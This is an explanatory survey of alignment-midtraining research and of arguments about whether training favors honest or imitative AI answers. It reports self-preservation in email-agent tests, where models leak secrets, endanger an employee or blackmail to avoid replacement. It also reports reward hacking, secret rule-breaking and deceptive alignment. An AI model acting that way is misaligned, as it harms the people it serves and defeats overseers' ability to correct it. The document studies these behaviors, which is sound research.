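Meta-learning needs practice tasks with known answers, but language models also learn from descriptions. Developers can therefore write documents about how an AI should behave and why, midtrain a model on them, and then fine-tune it on examples of good behavior. The midtrained weights are the initialization for alignment training, which teaches a model to behave as its developers intend.

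To test whether such a starting point matters, researchers can train two copies of a pretrained model on different documents, then fine-tune both on the same examples. Since fine-tuning is identical for both copies, any difference in their behavior larger than a change of seed would explain must come from the weights they had before it. Comparing two companies' models can't isolate this cause, because their architectures, data and training methods may also differ.

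But such a difference doesn't prove that the documents changed what the model learned from the examples. Documents that praise American products might make a model more pro-American by themselves, and fine-tuning might simply leave that attitude in place. Ruling this out takes four models, with and without the documents and with and without the examples. If T is how often a model shows the trait, the quantity of interest is

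interaction = (T with both − T with examples only) − (T with documents only − T with neither)

A positive interaction means that the documents and the examples together have more effect than the sum of their separate effects. Pretraining had this kind of effect in the diagonal network, where it changed what the network learned from the same fine-tuning example.

### Two explanations for the same taste in cheese

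A model spec is a document describing how a developer wants its models to behave. (Anthropic calls its spec for Claude a constitution.) In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on varied synthetic documents about a spec before fine-tuning them on examples of the behavior it describes.

In Li and colleagues' simplest experiment, the examples were chats that expressed opinions about cheese, such as a preference for cream cheese over Brie. Someone might hold these opinions because they like affordable things or because they like American things. Li and colleagues wrote one spec for each explanation and used the resulting documents to train two copies of Llama 3.1, a model with 8 billion weights. They then trained both copies on the same cheese chats.

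The copies generalized differently. The model trained on the affordability documents preferred cheaper items on topics such as art, transportation and fashion. The model trained on the America documents took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions. The researchers repeated the training with four seeds. Models trained on the documents and general chats, but not the cheese examples, showed weaker versions of these preferences, so the cheese examples also contributed.

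Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing Alignment Midtraining*, repeated the test with six models and calculated the interaction for each. The table gives it in percentage points:

| Model | Affordability | America |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama | −4.0 | +16.0 |
| Gemma | +11.5 | +4.3 |
| OLMo | −0.8 | +9.2 |
| Qwen | −2.5 | +2.0 |
| Mistral Nemo | +19.9 | +1.0 |
| Granite | +8.4 | +6.2 |

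Six of the twelve effects are clearly above zero, Gemma's effect for America is borderline, and the other five could be due to chance. The model with the largest effect for one value showed no reliable effect for the other. In three models, the America documents led to more pro-American answers without the cheese chats than with them. Baines and colleagues had to reconstruct some of the data and scoring, and trained each model only once. Still, their results suggest that documents often change a model's values directly, but less reliably change how it generalizes from ambiguous examples.

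### From chat examples to an email agent

Li and colleagues also tested harmful behavior by agents, which are models that take actions with software tools. In each test scenario, the model manages a company's email and discovers that the company may replace it. It can try to prevent this through harmful actions, such as leaking company secrets or endangering an employee. The fine-tuning examples were only short conversations, so they didn't show the model how to act in such a situation.

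The spec for this experiment discussed self-preservation directly. It explained how fear of being shut down can distort judgment, and it drew on Buddhist ideas about impermanence. The table shows how often two models with 32 billion weights took a harmful action:

| Training | Qwen2.5 | Qwen3 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Neither documents nor examples | 68% | 54% |
| Examples with written-out reasoning | 48% | 14% |
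| Documents, then the same kind of examples | 5% | 7% |

Baines and colleagues retested the released models and found similar rates for the last row, 3% and 11%, so this result is better supported than the cheese result. It is also a different kind of result. The cheese examples fit two rival motives equally well, whereas these examples showed the right behavior in conversation but left open how the model should act as an agent, which the documents helped to specify.

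With the documents, the models also needed 10 to 60 times fewer examples, depending on the model and the kind of example. But with up to 80,000 examples that included reasoning, Qwen3 did about as well without the documents. Both versions then took almost no harmful actions, so the test could no longer distinguish them.

The documents' content also mattered. Li and colleagues compared three specs that shared five rules. One stated only the rules, one also explained the values behind them, and one split them into more detailed rules. With the rules alone, Qwen2.5 misread its safety rules as justifying harmful actions in 20% of cases. The rate fell to 12% with more detailed rules and to 2% with explanations.

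### Documents about good and bad AIs

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) asked whether a model picks up its behavior from what people write about AI. They trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on 550 billion tokens. For some models, about 1% of the text was artificial articles, stories and textbook chapters in which an AI faces a high-stakes choice and acts well or badly.

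The test questions offered two actions, one of which was misaligned but useful to an AI that wanted to gain power or avoid shutdown. The researchers had based the artificial documents on some of these questions. They took the others from a textbook and wrote no documents for them. Before any fine-tuning, the models chose the misaligned action this often:

| Training text | Questions with matching documents | Textbook questions |
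| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% |
| Ordinary text with most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary text plus documents about misaligned AIs | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary text plus documents about aligned AIs | 9% | 6% |

Adding good examples worked better than removing bad ones. The documents about misaligned AIs had only a small effect, which didn't extend to the textbook questions.

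Tice and colleagues then gave all four models the same fine-tuning, with about 2 million conversations followed by training on pairs of better and worse answers. When instructed to be helpful, harmless and honest, the model pretrained with the aligned documents chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model pretrained on ordinary text. The safety examples in the fine-tuning mostly concerned harmful requests from users rather than an AI's own pursuit of power, so the fine-tuning left much of the tested behavior unspecified, as in Li and colleagues' agent experiment.

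Before fine-tuning, the model trained on the documents about misaligned AIs was more misaligned than the one trained on ordinary text, but after fine-tuning it was less misaligned. Tice and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning may more easily remove a behavior that the model has already learned to represent. A starting point that looks worse can therefore lead to a better final model, as in some of the grokking experiments.

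They also varied when the model saw the documents. Base models changed most when the documents came late, either during the last tenth of training or in a short extra stage at the end. This late training used about a tenth as many artificial tokens as adding documents throughout. After fine-tuning, models that had seen aligned documents throughout training chose the misaligned action 13.2% of the time, compared with 15.2% for models that had seen them only in the extra stage. Each setting had only one training run, so this 2-point gap doesn't show which timing is better.

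Tice and colleagues describe this kind of pretraining as a way to create good initializations. They suggest that a model that begins fine-tuning with values close to the intended ones may be less likely to acquire a bad goal early and then hide it from its trainers. They did not test this suggestion, which would be a case of high path dependence. Their models were too small for realistic agent tests, so the evidence comes from two-choice questions.

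### OpenAI's replication

In March 2026, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reported an attempt to reproduce the effect in a stronger model. The researchers took a pretrained model the size of o4-mini, an OpenAI model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. They trained one copy on 340 million tokens of Tice and colleagues' documents about aligned AIs, and another on the same amount about misaligned AIs. A third copy received neither set of documents.

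All three copies then went through the same reasoning training, which used fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (reinforcing a model's high-scoring attempts at tasks). The tasks were mainly mathematics, programming and questions that required reasoning. The researchers left out safety training so that it would not hide or amplify the effect of the documents.

On Tice and colleagues' own questions, the copies given aligned documents did best and those given misaligned documents did worst, as expected. But the differences were smaller than in the original study, and smaller still on the textbook questions.

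This order did not hold on seven other tests of answers to questions and written scenarios, one of which used real ChatGPT conversations that tended to provoke deception. The two copies trained on the documents scored about the same on five of the tests. The copy trained on documents about aligned AIs did better on a blackmail scenario, and the copy trained on documents about misaligned AIs did better on a test of concern for human well-being. Both did at least as well on all seven tests as the copy trained without the documents. This suggests that training on documents about AI alignment may have helped somewhat, however the AIs in them behaved.

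In the agent tests, models could secretly break rules or cheat on impossible programming tasks. Averaged over these tests, the three copies did not differ significantly. OpenAI concludes that the effects of midtraining tend to disappear after reasoning training and did not carry over to realistic tests in this model. The researchers note that using different documents, using more of them, or adding them earlier in pretraining might work better.

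### The Charter and the coins

Baines and colleagues built a more controlled test of ambiguous data. In their fictional world, an AI dispatcher assigns trading crews to voyages. It can follow the Charter, a set of rules that never mentions price, or choose the cheapest crew to save coins. Under the Charter, a crew qualifies if it has enough skill, any required specialty and fewer than three voyages that week. Priority goes to the qualifying crew with the fewest voyages that year, and further rules break ties.

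In an ambiguous example, both motives lead to the same choice. In one, five crews are available for a voyage of difficulty 4. Only Kest's crew is skilled enough, and its quote of 405 coins is also the lowest, with the next lowest at 510. The answer is only the chosen crew's name, with no reason.

The researchers trained copies of GLM-4.5-Air, a model with about 110 billion weights, on 190 million tokens of documents about dispatchers who followed the Charter or saved coins. A control copy read unrelated text. After the same general chat training, each copy trained on 8,192 dispatch examples. The researchers then tested the copies on voyages where the motives led to different choices. The table gives the share of choices that followed the Charter:

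| Documents | Only ambiguous examples | 2% of examples favor Coin | 2% of examples favor the Charter |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Charter | 90% | 13% | 92% |
| Unrelated text | 37% | 5% | 77% |
| Coin | 5% | 0% | 38% |

When all the examples were ambiguous, the starting point largely determined which motive the model followed. Replacing just 164 of them with examples that favored Coin reduced Charter choices from 90% to 13% and the advantage over the control copy from 53 points to 8.

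In the opposite direction, examples that favored the Charter reduced how often the Coin-trained copy chose Coin, from 92% to 46%. Baines and colleagues also call this a reversal, but the copy still chose Coin more often than the Charter, which it chose 38% of the time.

The 164 examples are the only ones that distinguish the two motives, which makes their effect less surprising. The other 8,028 fit both. A model that always chooses the cheapest crew fits the whole training set, whereas a model that follows the Charter gets those 164 examples (2%) wrong. Similarly, in the two-input model, a single example that contradicted the honest rule was enough to rule it out, whatever the starting weights.

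A mixture that favors neither motive is a better test of how well the starting point's effect lasts through further training. Baines and colleagues tried a mixture of 80% ambiguous examples, 10% that favored the Charter and 10% that favored Coin, and it also removed most of the documents' effect. They expect realistic training data to include some examples that conflict with the intended motive.

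The fine-tuned models also differed in how they responded to price. The crew that the Charter selected usually cost about 1.5 times as much as the cheapest one. After training on only ambiguous examples, models with the Charter documents kept choosing that crew even when the researchers raised its price. When 2% of the training examples were Coin examples, they chose it much less often as its price rose.

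More documents helped only a little. The table shows Charter choices for models of different sizes, with the control copy's result in brackets:

| Model | Tokens of Charter documents | Only ambiguous examples | 2% of examples favor Coin |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 3, 12 billion weights | 50 million | 65% (22%) | 9% (8%) |
| Gemma 3, 27 billion weights | 190 million | 75% (43%) | 5% (10%) |
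| GLM-4.5-Air | 190 million | 90% (37%) | 13% (5%) |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 1 billion | 89% (no control) | 17% (no control) |

In a Gemma model with 4 billion weights, the documents had almost no effect even when all the examples were ambiguous. Most of these results come from a single training run, so small differences between them may be due to chance.

Baines and colleagues also added conflicting examples to Li and colleagues' agent experiment. In Qwen2.5, replacing 2% of the good examples with bad ones raised the rate of harmful actions from 6% to 31% with the documents and from 44% to 65% without them. The documents' advantage shrank only from 38 points to 34. It may have persisted because the other 98% of the examples supported the intended behavior, whereas the dispatch examples were ambiguous, though the experiments differ in many other ways. With 20% bad examples, the model with the documents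 took harmful actions 67% of the time, about as often as before any of this training.

### Rules that appear only in the documents

Fine-tuning examples can also omit part of the intended behavior. To study this, Baines and colleagues fine-tuned models on examples that always followed the Charter but never depended on two of its seven rules for choosing a crew, one of which was the limit of three voyages a week. The models could learn these two rules only from the documents.

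Every model learned the five demonstrated rules almost perfectly, with or without the Charter documents. When the choice depended on one of the two rules that were not demonstrated, the documents raised the share of choices that followed the Charter from 19% to 53% in GLM-4.5-Air and from 26% to 37% in the larger Gemma model. If a model is first trained on documents that describe all the rules, its behavior can therefore extend beyond the examples, but not reliably.

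Part of this benefit came from worked examples in the documents, which showed a dispatcher applying the rules to particular crews. When the researchers replaced the worked examples of the two missing rules with general descriptions, the benefit shrank. In a related experiment, they removed the worked examples of every rule and fine-tuned the 12-billion-weight Gemma model on ambiguous choices. The model then followed the Charter 37% of the time, compared with 65% when the worked examples were included and 22% without Charter documents. This reliance on worked examples matters if a developer wants a model to behave well in situations that nobody can demonstrate.

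A second fictional setting gave a similar result. The researchers invented "Python 4", a version of Python with odd rules, such as ending every line with two semicolons. They trained models on documents about it, then fine-tuned them on programs that used only four of the eight tested rules. As GLM-4.5-Air trained on more programs, its use of the four demonstrated rules rose from 76% to 91%, while its use of the other four fell from 75% to 50%. A control model fine-tuned without first seeing the documents never used the other four, so the documents still had a large effect. But fine-tuning weakened that effect, even though nothing in the programs was meant to contradict the documents.

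### Reinforcement learning and what the model says

The dispatch experiments so far used supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to reproduce given answers. Baines and colleagues compared this with reinforcement learning, using the same starting weights for both. To get a model that could reason, they trained a base version of Gemma 4 on the documents and added the resulting change in its weights to the public chat version.

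After supervised fine-tuning on ambiguous choices, the Charter documents increased Charter choices by 34 percentage points according to the paper's main text, but by 20 according to its full results. After reinforcement learning without written reasoning, they increased Charter choices by only 8 points, and all the models mostly chose the cheapest crew. When the model could reason before choosing, the documents increased Charter choices moderately before reinforcement learning and slightly less after it.

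The model often included ideas from the Charter in its written reasoning, sometimes in the documents' exact words, but it still chose the cheapest crew. The information remained in the weights but no longer determined the model's choice.

Conversation didn't reveal the change either. The GLM-4.5-Air model that followed the Charter 90% of the time knew the rules about as well as the one that followed it 13% of the time, and recited them about as often. The two were also about equally likely to favor rules over profit in questions such as whether to honor a fairness policy or buy from a cheaper supplier. A developer who only talked to the models would have concluded that both had the intended motive.

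*Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) found an even sharper contrast. It studied reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score by exploiting a flaw in a task instead of solving it. Models that learn to do this can also become misaligned in unrelated situations. Jose and Stastny tried to prevent this wider misalignment by first training a model with 70 billion weights on documents that presented reward hacking as an acceptable way to help developers find flaws.

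The model's responses were then positive about reward hacking, even when the researchers argued against it. But after it learned to exploit programming tests through reinforcement learning, it became more misaligned than models without the documents. Its misalignment scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 across runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for those models. Giving models a similar message in the prompt during reinforcement learning did prevent the wider misalignment.

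### Why the results disagree

Model size explains some of the differences but not the overall pattern. In the dispatch experiments, the documents had no effect on the smallest model and the strongest effect on the largest. But Tice and colleagues found strong effects in models with 6.9 billion weights, and OpenAI found little effect in a much more capable model. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (O'Brien, Young and colleagues, 2026), the method worked in a model with 120 billion weights but not reliably in related models with 30 billion or 550 billion.

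O'Brien and colleagues trained a model on documents describing a special mode, named with an invented word, in which AIs may misbehave although they behave well everywhere else. They then fine-tuned the model on harmful advice with that word in the prompt. When the word was absent, the model gave misaligned answers in 17% of broader tests, compared with 41% for a model fine-tuned with the same prompts but not trained on the documents. The method failed at other model sizes. The researchers think this is because it is sensitive to the training settings, which may need adjusting for each size.

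The documents differ too. Li and colleagues' documents explained the reasons for particular behavior, whereas OpenAI's described how AIs acted in fictional situations. This difference can't explain why OpenAI's results differ from those of Tice and colleagues, because both used the same collection, though OpenAI used less of it and did not mix it with ordinary text.

It may also matter whether the documents add an association or are meant to replace one. Jose and Stastny trained another model on documents that linked reward hacking with consequentialism, the view that only outcomes make actions right or wrong. The original model didn't strongly associate the two. After also learning to exploit the programming tests, the model gave many more consequentialist answers than it did after either kind of training alone. The repeated cheese test showed this kind of interaction only inconsistently.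 Jose and Stastny suggest that their other documents failed because pretraining had already linked reward hacking with misalignment. That doesn't explain why a few examples were enough to override the Charter, which belonged to an invented world.

The kind of later training is a better-supported explanation, because Baines and colleagues varied it while keeping the starting weights fixed. But reinforcement learning doesn't always erase the effect. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments at Anthropic in which training on documents about Claude's constitution and stories about admirable AIs reduced blackmail in a test scenario from 65% to 19%. Of the several starting points compared for reinforcement learning, those that included constitution documents kept their advantage throughout.

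That reinforcement learning rewarded harmless behavior, so it encouraged the same behavior as the documents. OpenAI's reinforcement learning rewarded correct answers to problems that had little to do with values. Even ordinary fine-tuning on an unrelated subject can remove an effect of earlier training. In *Alignment midtraining for animals* (Brazilek and Tidmarsh, 2026), a model trained on documents about compassion for animals scored 77% on a test of such compassion, compared with 40% for a model trained on questions and answers. This advantage disappeared after training on 5,000 unrelated examples. Kutasov and colleagues caution that their results may depend on details of Anthropic's training and that their methods can't replace good reinforcement learning.

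How closely the tests resemble the documents also matters. The differences OpenAI found were largest on the questions behind the documents, smaller on the textbook questions, and absent on average in the agent tests. But close resemblance isn't always necessary. Kutasov and colleagues' stories were not about blackmail, and many described ordinary conversations, yet they reduced blackmail by an agent. OpenAI ran its agent tests after extensive training on other tasks, so that training, the lack of resemblance, or both could explain the absence of a difference. Testing all the copies on the same tasks just before and just after reasoning training would help to separate the two effects.

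## Could a starting point favor honest answers over imitative ones?

The documents in those experiments described how an AI should behave, and researchers could check whether the models behaved that way. Honesty is harder to check, because an imitative model gives the expected answer to every question its labelers can judge. In 2021, Paul Christiano gave two reasons to expect that ordinary training on people's answers leads to an imitative model.

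### Why imitation might win

Christiano restates both reasons in *A naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization*. A model that already predicts people can reuse that ability to produce the answers they expect, but to answer honestly it may have to learn to translate its internal concepts into language. Imitation also fits the training data better if the data contain predictable mistakes.

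The simplicity argument measures solutions by description length, the number of bits needed to specify them. For a learner that favors short descriptions, each extra bit halves a solution's probability before any data come in. Christiano supposes that the world model takes N bits, where N might be a trillion. An honest solution needs another 10,000 bits for the rules that translate the world model into language, while an imitative one needs only 1,000 for a rule that looks up what the labeler would write. Both solutions need the world model, so N cancels out, and the 9,000-bit difference makes imitation 2^9,000 times as probable as honesty at the start.

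Mistakes in the labels could favor imitation even if honesty were the simpler solution. Suppose the honest solution took 1,000 fewer bits to describe than the imitative one, and the training set contained a million yes-or-no answers. To fit a wrong label, the honest solution has to record it as an exception, and picking out one example in a million takes about 20 bits. The imitative solution doesn't have to record these exceptions if its model of the labeler predicts the mistakes, so about fifty mistakes would cancel the honest solution's advantage.

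Imitation may not be simpler than honesty. Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* (2022) illustrates the disagreement using an AI that guards a diamond. The AI has already computed the diamond's location, so reporting it might take less machinery than simulating everything a person would think. A penalty on complexity would then favor honesty. But if the AI represents the world as individual atoms, translating that representation into a statement about a diamond could be harder than simulating the person, and the same penalty would favor imitation.

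Christiano has also described how a model could give the same wrong answers without predicting what anyone would say. It could translate its concepts into human ones by generating the video a situation would produce and working out what that video appears to show. If someone has tampered with the camera, the model would report the fake scene.

### Paying for language only once

Christiano's proposed remedy starts from a redundancy in the honest solution, which specifies language twice, once in its translation rules and once in its model of the people who speak it. Similarly, if a form asks for the same phone number twice and the reader knows the two entries must match, only one needs to be filled in.

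To exploit this, the network gets two output parts, or "heads", on top of one world model. One head answers honestly and the other predicts the labeler. The learner then specifies the network in two stages:

1. Specify both heads and half of the world model, leaving out all facts about how people answer questions. This takes N/2 + 11,000 bits.
2. Fill in the rest of the world model, including the people, but accept only versions in which the two heads agree on a set of reliable examples.

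Without the agreement condition, the second stage would take N/2 bits. But most ways of filling in the people would make them use words wrongly, and the heads would disagree. Christiano supposes that only one in 2^10,000 versions passes. Ruling out the rest in advance saves 10,000 bits, so the total is

(N/2 + 11,000) + (N/2 − 10,000) = N + 1,000

This equals the number of bits that imitation requires, so the scheme removes the bias against honesty without creating one in its favor. Christiano doubts that it could favor honesty. A network can always make the heads agree by copying one onto the other, so agreement can't save more bits than the honest head requires. The saving also depends on his assumption that a random model of people is about as likely to use language correctly as a random set of translation rules. Because the heads agree on the reliable examples, something else has to ensure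 that the head the designer uses is the honest one.

That is the purpose of his second step, which uses two labeling processes. In the simple process, one person answers the question. The complex process uses more footage, more people and help from other AI systems. A small dataset contains only cases that the simple process gets right. A larger one adds cases, perhaps a tenth as many, in which the complex process catches a mistake by the simple one.

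The heads must agree on the small dataset, but the first head must also fit the large one. It therefore can't imitate the simple process, though it might imitate the complex one. Christiano supposes that this would take 2,000 bits, since a model can't easily predict other AI systems as large as itself. The main combinations then compare as follows:

| First head | Second head | Bits for the heads | Bits saved by agreement | Total |
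| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Honest | Imitates simple process | 11,000 | 10,000 | N + 1,000 |
| Honest | Imitates complex process | 12,000 | 10,000 | N + 2,000 |
| Imitates complex process | Honest | 12,000 | 10,000 | N + 2,000 |
| Imitates complex process | Imitates complex process | 2,000 | 0 | N + 2,000 |
| Imitates complex process | Imitates simple process | At least 2,000 | Under 1,000, by assumption | Over N + 1,000 |

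The top row is the intended result and the least demanding one. Christiano calls the assumptions behind it "somewhat-heroic", and soon afterward he wrote that he didn't think the algorithm had avoided the two problems. He remained reasonably optimistic that some approach could avoid them.

### From description length to starting weights

To apply this argument to a neural network, Christiano treats gradient descent as a search for weights that fit the data while staying close to the starting weights. Squared distance from the starting weights replaces description length. This is the nearest-solution rule again, but it is only a rough approximation for deeper networks.

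In this picture, a designer can make a solution cheaper by moving the start toward it. Let θ_H be the honest weights and θ_I the imitative ones. If the designer shifts the starting weights by s, then

change in (squared distance to θ_H − squared distance to θ_I) = −2s · (θ_H − θ_I)

Only the part of the shift that points from the imitative weights toward the honest ones affects which are closer to the starting point. In the two-input model, the honest weights (2, 0) and the imitative weights (0, 2) are both at a squared distance of 4 from (0, 0). From (1, −1), the squared distance is 2 to the honest weights and 10 to the imitative ones. But in a large network, many settings of the weights implement each solution, and nobody knows which direction separates the honest settings from the imitative ones.

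Christiano's two stages would look for a suitable start indirectly, by using the first stage to learn an initialization for the second. The first-stage weights stay close to the original start, and the second-stage weights stay close to the first-stage weights while making the heads agree. His objective favors first-stage weights with few nearby settings that make the heads agree, because agreement then rules out more alternatives.

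As in MAML, every change to the starting point would require a new round of training. Christiano hoped to avoid this by alternating updates to the two sets of weights.

Squared distance causes a problem of its own, which Christiano acknowledged. Changing a weight by 2 in one stage adds 4 to the total, but changing it by 1 in each of the two stages adds only 2. Training would therefore tend to spread every change over both stages, but the argument works only if the facts about people stay out of the first. A penalty on the absolute change would avoid this, because the total would rise by 2 either way.

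### Ways to satisfy the agreement condition without honesty

Evan Hubinger worked through the scheme with Christiano, and his *Answering questions honestly instead of predicting human answers* (2021) describes several ways it fails. Hubinger treats the problem as a contest in which a defender proposes a way to rank solutions by simplicity, and an attacker looks for an unintended solution that ranks at least as high as the honest one.

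One attack repurposes the agreement condition, which lets a network rule out versions of its world model using almost no bits. Instead of using the condition to compare honest and imitative answers, the network could require its world model to predict one part of each training input from the rest. An imitative network could do this, and it would save a great many bits.

An honest network could impose both requirements. But a world model that predicts the training inputs may already contain most of what can be learned about language. Agreement between the heads would then save little more, and the honest network would again be at a disadvantage because it needs translation rules.

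Hubinger proposes to fix this by checking the condition on all possible inputs, so that it no longer carries information about the training set. But honest and imitative answers should differ on some of those inputs, such as those where a person has been deceived. The condition must therefore require the heads to agree only on questions that the person should be able to answer correctly, and the network needs a way to identify those questions.

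This allows another attack, which Hubinger calls "rocks for brains". The network can fill in people who understand nothing. Then no question passes the test, so the heads never have to agree. Such people wouldn't fit the training data, but they still ruin the scheme, because the saving is large only if the condition is hard to satisfy. These people satisfy it easily.

Hubinger thinks this problem is basically fatal to the repaired version, just as the first attack seems fatal to the original. One possible fix is to define the questions without referring to the model of people, for instance as questions about basic facts. He thinks a simple definition may not be very hard to find.

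A network could also make agreement easier by choosing people who never bring about some complicated event. If nobody decides to live for a million years, the network doesn't have to work out how such a person would answer questions. To discourage this, Christiano suggested holding the honest head fixed when training the heads to agree, so that training can't make agreement easier by simplifying the world. In Hubinger's analysis of a related procedure, this gives the intended solution a twofold advantage over the one that avoids the event, which may not be enough.

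All these attacks assume a learner that reliably finds the simplest description and a network that neatly separates its world model, its reasoning and its answers. Gradient descent might never find such loopholes, but it might not find the intended solution either.

### What a favorable start would need

Without a special training scheme, starting weights could favor honesty only if they made the honest solution easier to reach than the imitative one and that advantage lasted through training. The labels would also have to avoid rewarding imitation, since even a few conflicting examples can override most of the starting point's effect, as they did in the Charter experiments.

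Christiano doesn't require perfect labels. Suppose someone counts the chairs in a room and misses one that is hidden from view. If the model can't detect the hidden chair either, the wrong label does no harm, because an honest answer would be the same. Mistakes are harmful when the model can recognize and predict them. To avoid these, Christiano suggests training only on comparisons where the labelers are confident that one answer is better than the other. The model could also help by explaining how the labelers might have gone wrong.

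Whether the difference would last is uncertain. *Deceptive Alignment & Thinking Monitor in LLMs*, a talk summary, describes alignment training as a small adjustment after which models tend to return to what they learned in pretraining. If that is right, a preference for either honesty or imitation would last longer if it came from pretraining than if it came from alignment training.

### Does pretraining give honesty a head start?

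A pretrained model might already represent whether a statement is true. Fine-tuning would then only have to connect that representation to the model's answers.

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, searched for such a representation without labels. They looked for a direction in a model's activations (the internal signals it computes for an input) along which a statement and its negation have opposite values. Across six models and ten sets of questions, answers read from this direction were on average 4% more accurate than the models' own. These answers also stayed accurate when the prompt led the model to answer wrongly.

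In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* (2023), Mallen, Brumley and colleagues fine-tuned models to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name "Alice" and to make systematic mistakes when it contained "Bob". In the addition task, for example, the models had to accept Bob's sums if the first digit was one too high. The researchers made 96 models from eight base models and 12 sets of questions.

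They then trained linear probes, simple classifiers that predict a property from a model's activations, using only prompts with Alice. In those prompts, the model gives the correct answer, so a probe could learn to track either the truth or the model's output. Only the prompts with Bob could show which one it had learned.

In the middle layers, the probes usually tracked the truth. The best method closed 89% of the gap between following Bob's mistakes and giving the right answers. When the researchers trained it only on easy questions with Alice and tested it on hard ones with Bob, it still closed 75% of the gap. In later layers, some probes followed the model's output instead.

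This is a small version of the choice between honesty and imitation. A linear probe can't change the features it receives, so it works like a network in the lazy regime, and the layer supplying those features helps determine which rule the probe learns. But the experiment doesn't show that the advantage for honest answers came from pretraining. Fine-tuning had taught the models Alice's correct answers along with Bob's mistakes, so computing the truth was still useful.

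*Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) examines how models judge statements with and without negation. Linear probes could read the truth almost perfectly from every model, yet several base models gave answers that didn't reflect it. The versions with post-training, which turns a base model into an assistant, answered much better. So the information was already there before post-training, which connected it to the answers.

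Post-training can also weaken that connection. Laubrock had six base models and their post-trained versions judge whether a person or an AI had written a German text. Probes separated the two kinds of text well, but the models' answers did not, and post-training made the answers less accurate on average.

Laubrock then added 2,000 correctly labeled news texts to a model's fine-tuning data. This improved its judgments of newspaper articles and textbook summaries but reversed them for chat messages, where the model tended to rate human messages as more AI-like than AI messages. A probe trained on the base model's activations for news texts made the same kind of error. In this case the starting features did help determine how fine-tuning generalized, and training on correct labels produced a rule that failed on chat messages.

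There is another reason not to treat a successful probe as proof of a head start. *Cognitive Dissonance* (2023) reports that probes and answers disagree mostly when one of them is uncertain, which means many of these disagreements are not cases where a model's confident answer conflicts with its internal representation.

Zolfaghari (2026), in *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses*, fine-tuned copies of five models on either correct or incorrect answers. Probes could distinguish the activations of the two groups almost perfectly, but the probes' performance fell almost to chance when Zolfaghari reworded the questions. Attempts to change the models' answers by adjusting the activations were inconclusive.

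Even if a pretrained model reliably represents what is true, that starting point might not favor honest answers, because pretraining also teaches the model to predict what people write. The model may already have much of what it needs for either honest or imitative answers, and the result depends on which of the two representations further training can more easily connect to its output.

### Learning the task or copying the supervisor

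*Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) comes closest to testing this. The OpenAI researchers fine-tuned strong models on labels from much weaker ones, just as people may one day have to supervise AI systems that know more than they do. The strong model, or student, could learn either the intended task or to copy the weak supervisor, including its mistakes.

They measured success by the share of the performance gap that the student recovered:

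share recovered = (student − supervisor)/(ceiling − supervisor)

The ceiling is the performance of the same strong model after training on correct labels. A student that copied its supervisor perfectly would score 0. On language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the gap between its supervisor and the ceiling when the supervisor was a GPT-2-level model. Students usually recovered only about 10% when predicting which chatbot answers people would prefer.

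For this preference task, the researchers also changed the student's starting weights by fine-tuning it to predict the text of the conversations and candidate answers, without showing it which answers people preferred. They then trained it on the weak labels. The extra fine-tuning raised the recovered share by about 10–20 percentage points, even though the ceiling model received it too. Starting weights with more relevant features can therefore help a student avoid repeating its supervisor's mistakes. However, some of the candidate answers may have come from people or stronger models, so the extra text could have helped the student indirectly.

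The researchers measured accuracy, which isn't a direct test of honesty. A student can become more accurate by learning the task better without adopting a different rule for cases where the supervisor is wrong.

The advantage of a good start can also fade during training. When the student was much stronger than the supervisor, its accuracy on the preference task often rose and then fell before it had seen all the training data once. On language tasks, stopping at the best moment would have raised the recovered share by 15 percentage points over training to the end, but the researchers could identify that moment only by using the correct labels.

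Burns and colleagues found that larger student models copied fewer of their supervisor's mistakes. This pattern may not hold when the supervisors are human, because the students had learned from human writing and had no particular reason to be good at predicting a small language model. Future models will probably be very good at predicting people, so copying human labelers may be easier for them.

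In a simplified experiment, the researchers made the supervisor easy to copy by giving it a subset of the student's own features. The student did hardly better than the supervisor. When the labels were equally accurate but their mistakes were random, the student did much better than its labels. How well the starting point works therefore depends on how easily the student can predict the mistakes.

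### The case that a capable start favors deception

Mark Xu argues in *Pre-Training + Fine-Tuning Favors Deception* that starting from a pretrained model makes deceptive alignment more likely. A deceptively aligned model does well in training only because this serves some other goal. An imitative model need not have a goal of its own, but like a deceptive model, it uses its knowledge of people to produce answers they approve of.

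Xu assumes that pretraining has produced a model that pursues the pretraining objective, and considers what fine-tuning would do to it:

| The model after pretraining | Why fine-tuning may lead to deception |
| --- | --- |
| Has the pretraining objective as its own goal | Replacing the goal is about as hard as learning one from scratch, but the model already understands what people approve of and can use this to serve its old goal. |
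| Pursues whatever it represents as the training objective | The model can work out the new objective as it runs, which may be faster than training can redirect its goal. |
| Is already deceptive | The model understands training and probably expected the fine-tuning, so it only has to work out the new objective. |

A model trained on the final task from the beginning would learn its goal while it was still too weak to deceive anyone. But Xu doesn't conclude that pretraining is bad overall. His comparison assumes equal final capabilities, and he expects that training on the final task alone would often produce a less capable model, which could be dangerous in other ways. He also grants that a detailed world model lets training start building the right goal sooner.

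The argument's weakest point is its assumption that the pretrained model pursues an objective. One reader objected that language models don't have the objective of predicting text well. The reader argued that a model generating text has no correct next word to predict, and that training has just given it many habits that match human writing. The reader thought the argument might apply to models trained by reinforcement learning on one task and then another. Xu offers no experiments, so his argument is a reason to test whether capable starting points lead to deception, not evidence that they do.

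### How researchers could test it

No published experiment appears to have varied only a model's starting weights and measured whether it then answers honestly or imitatively. Researchers could run such a test with existing models.

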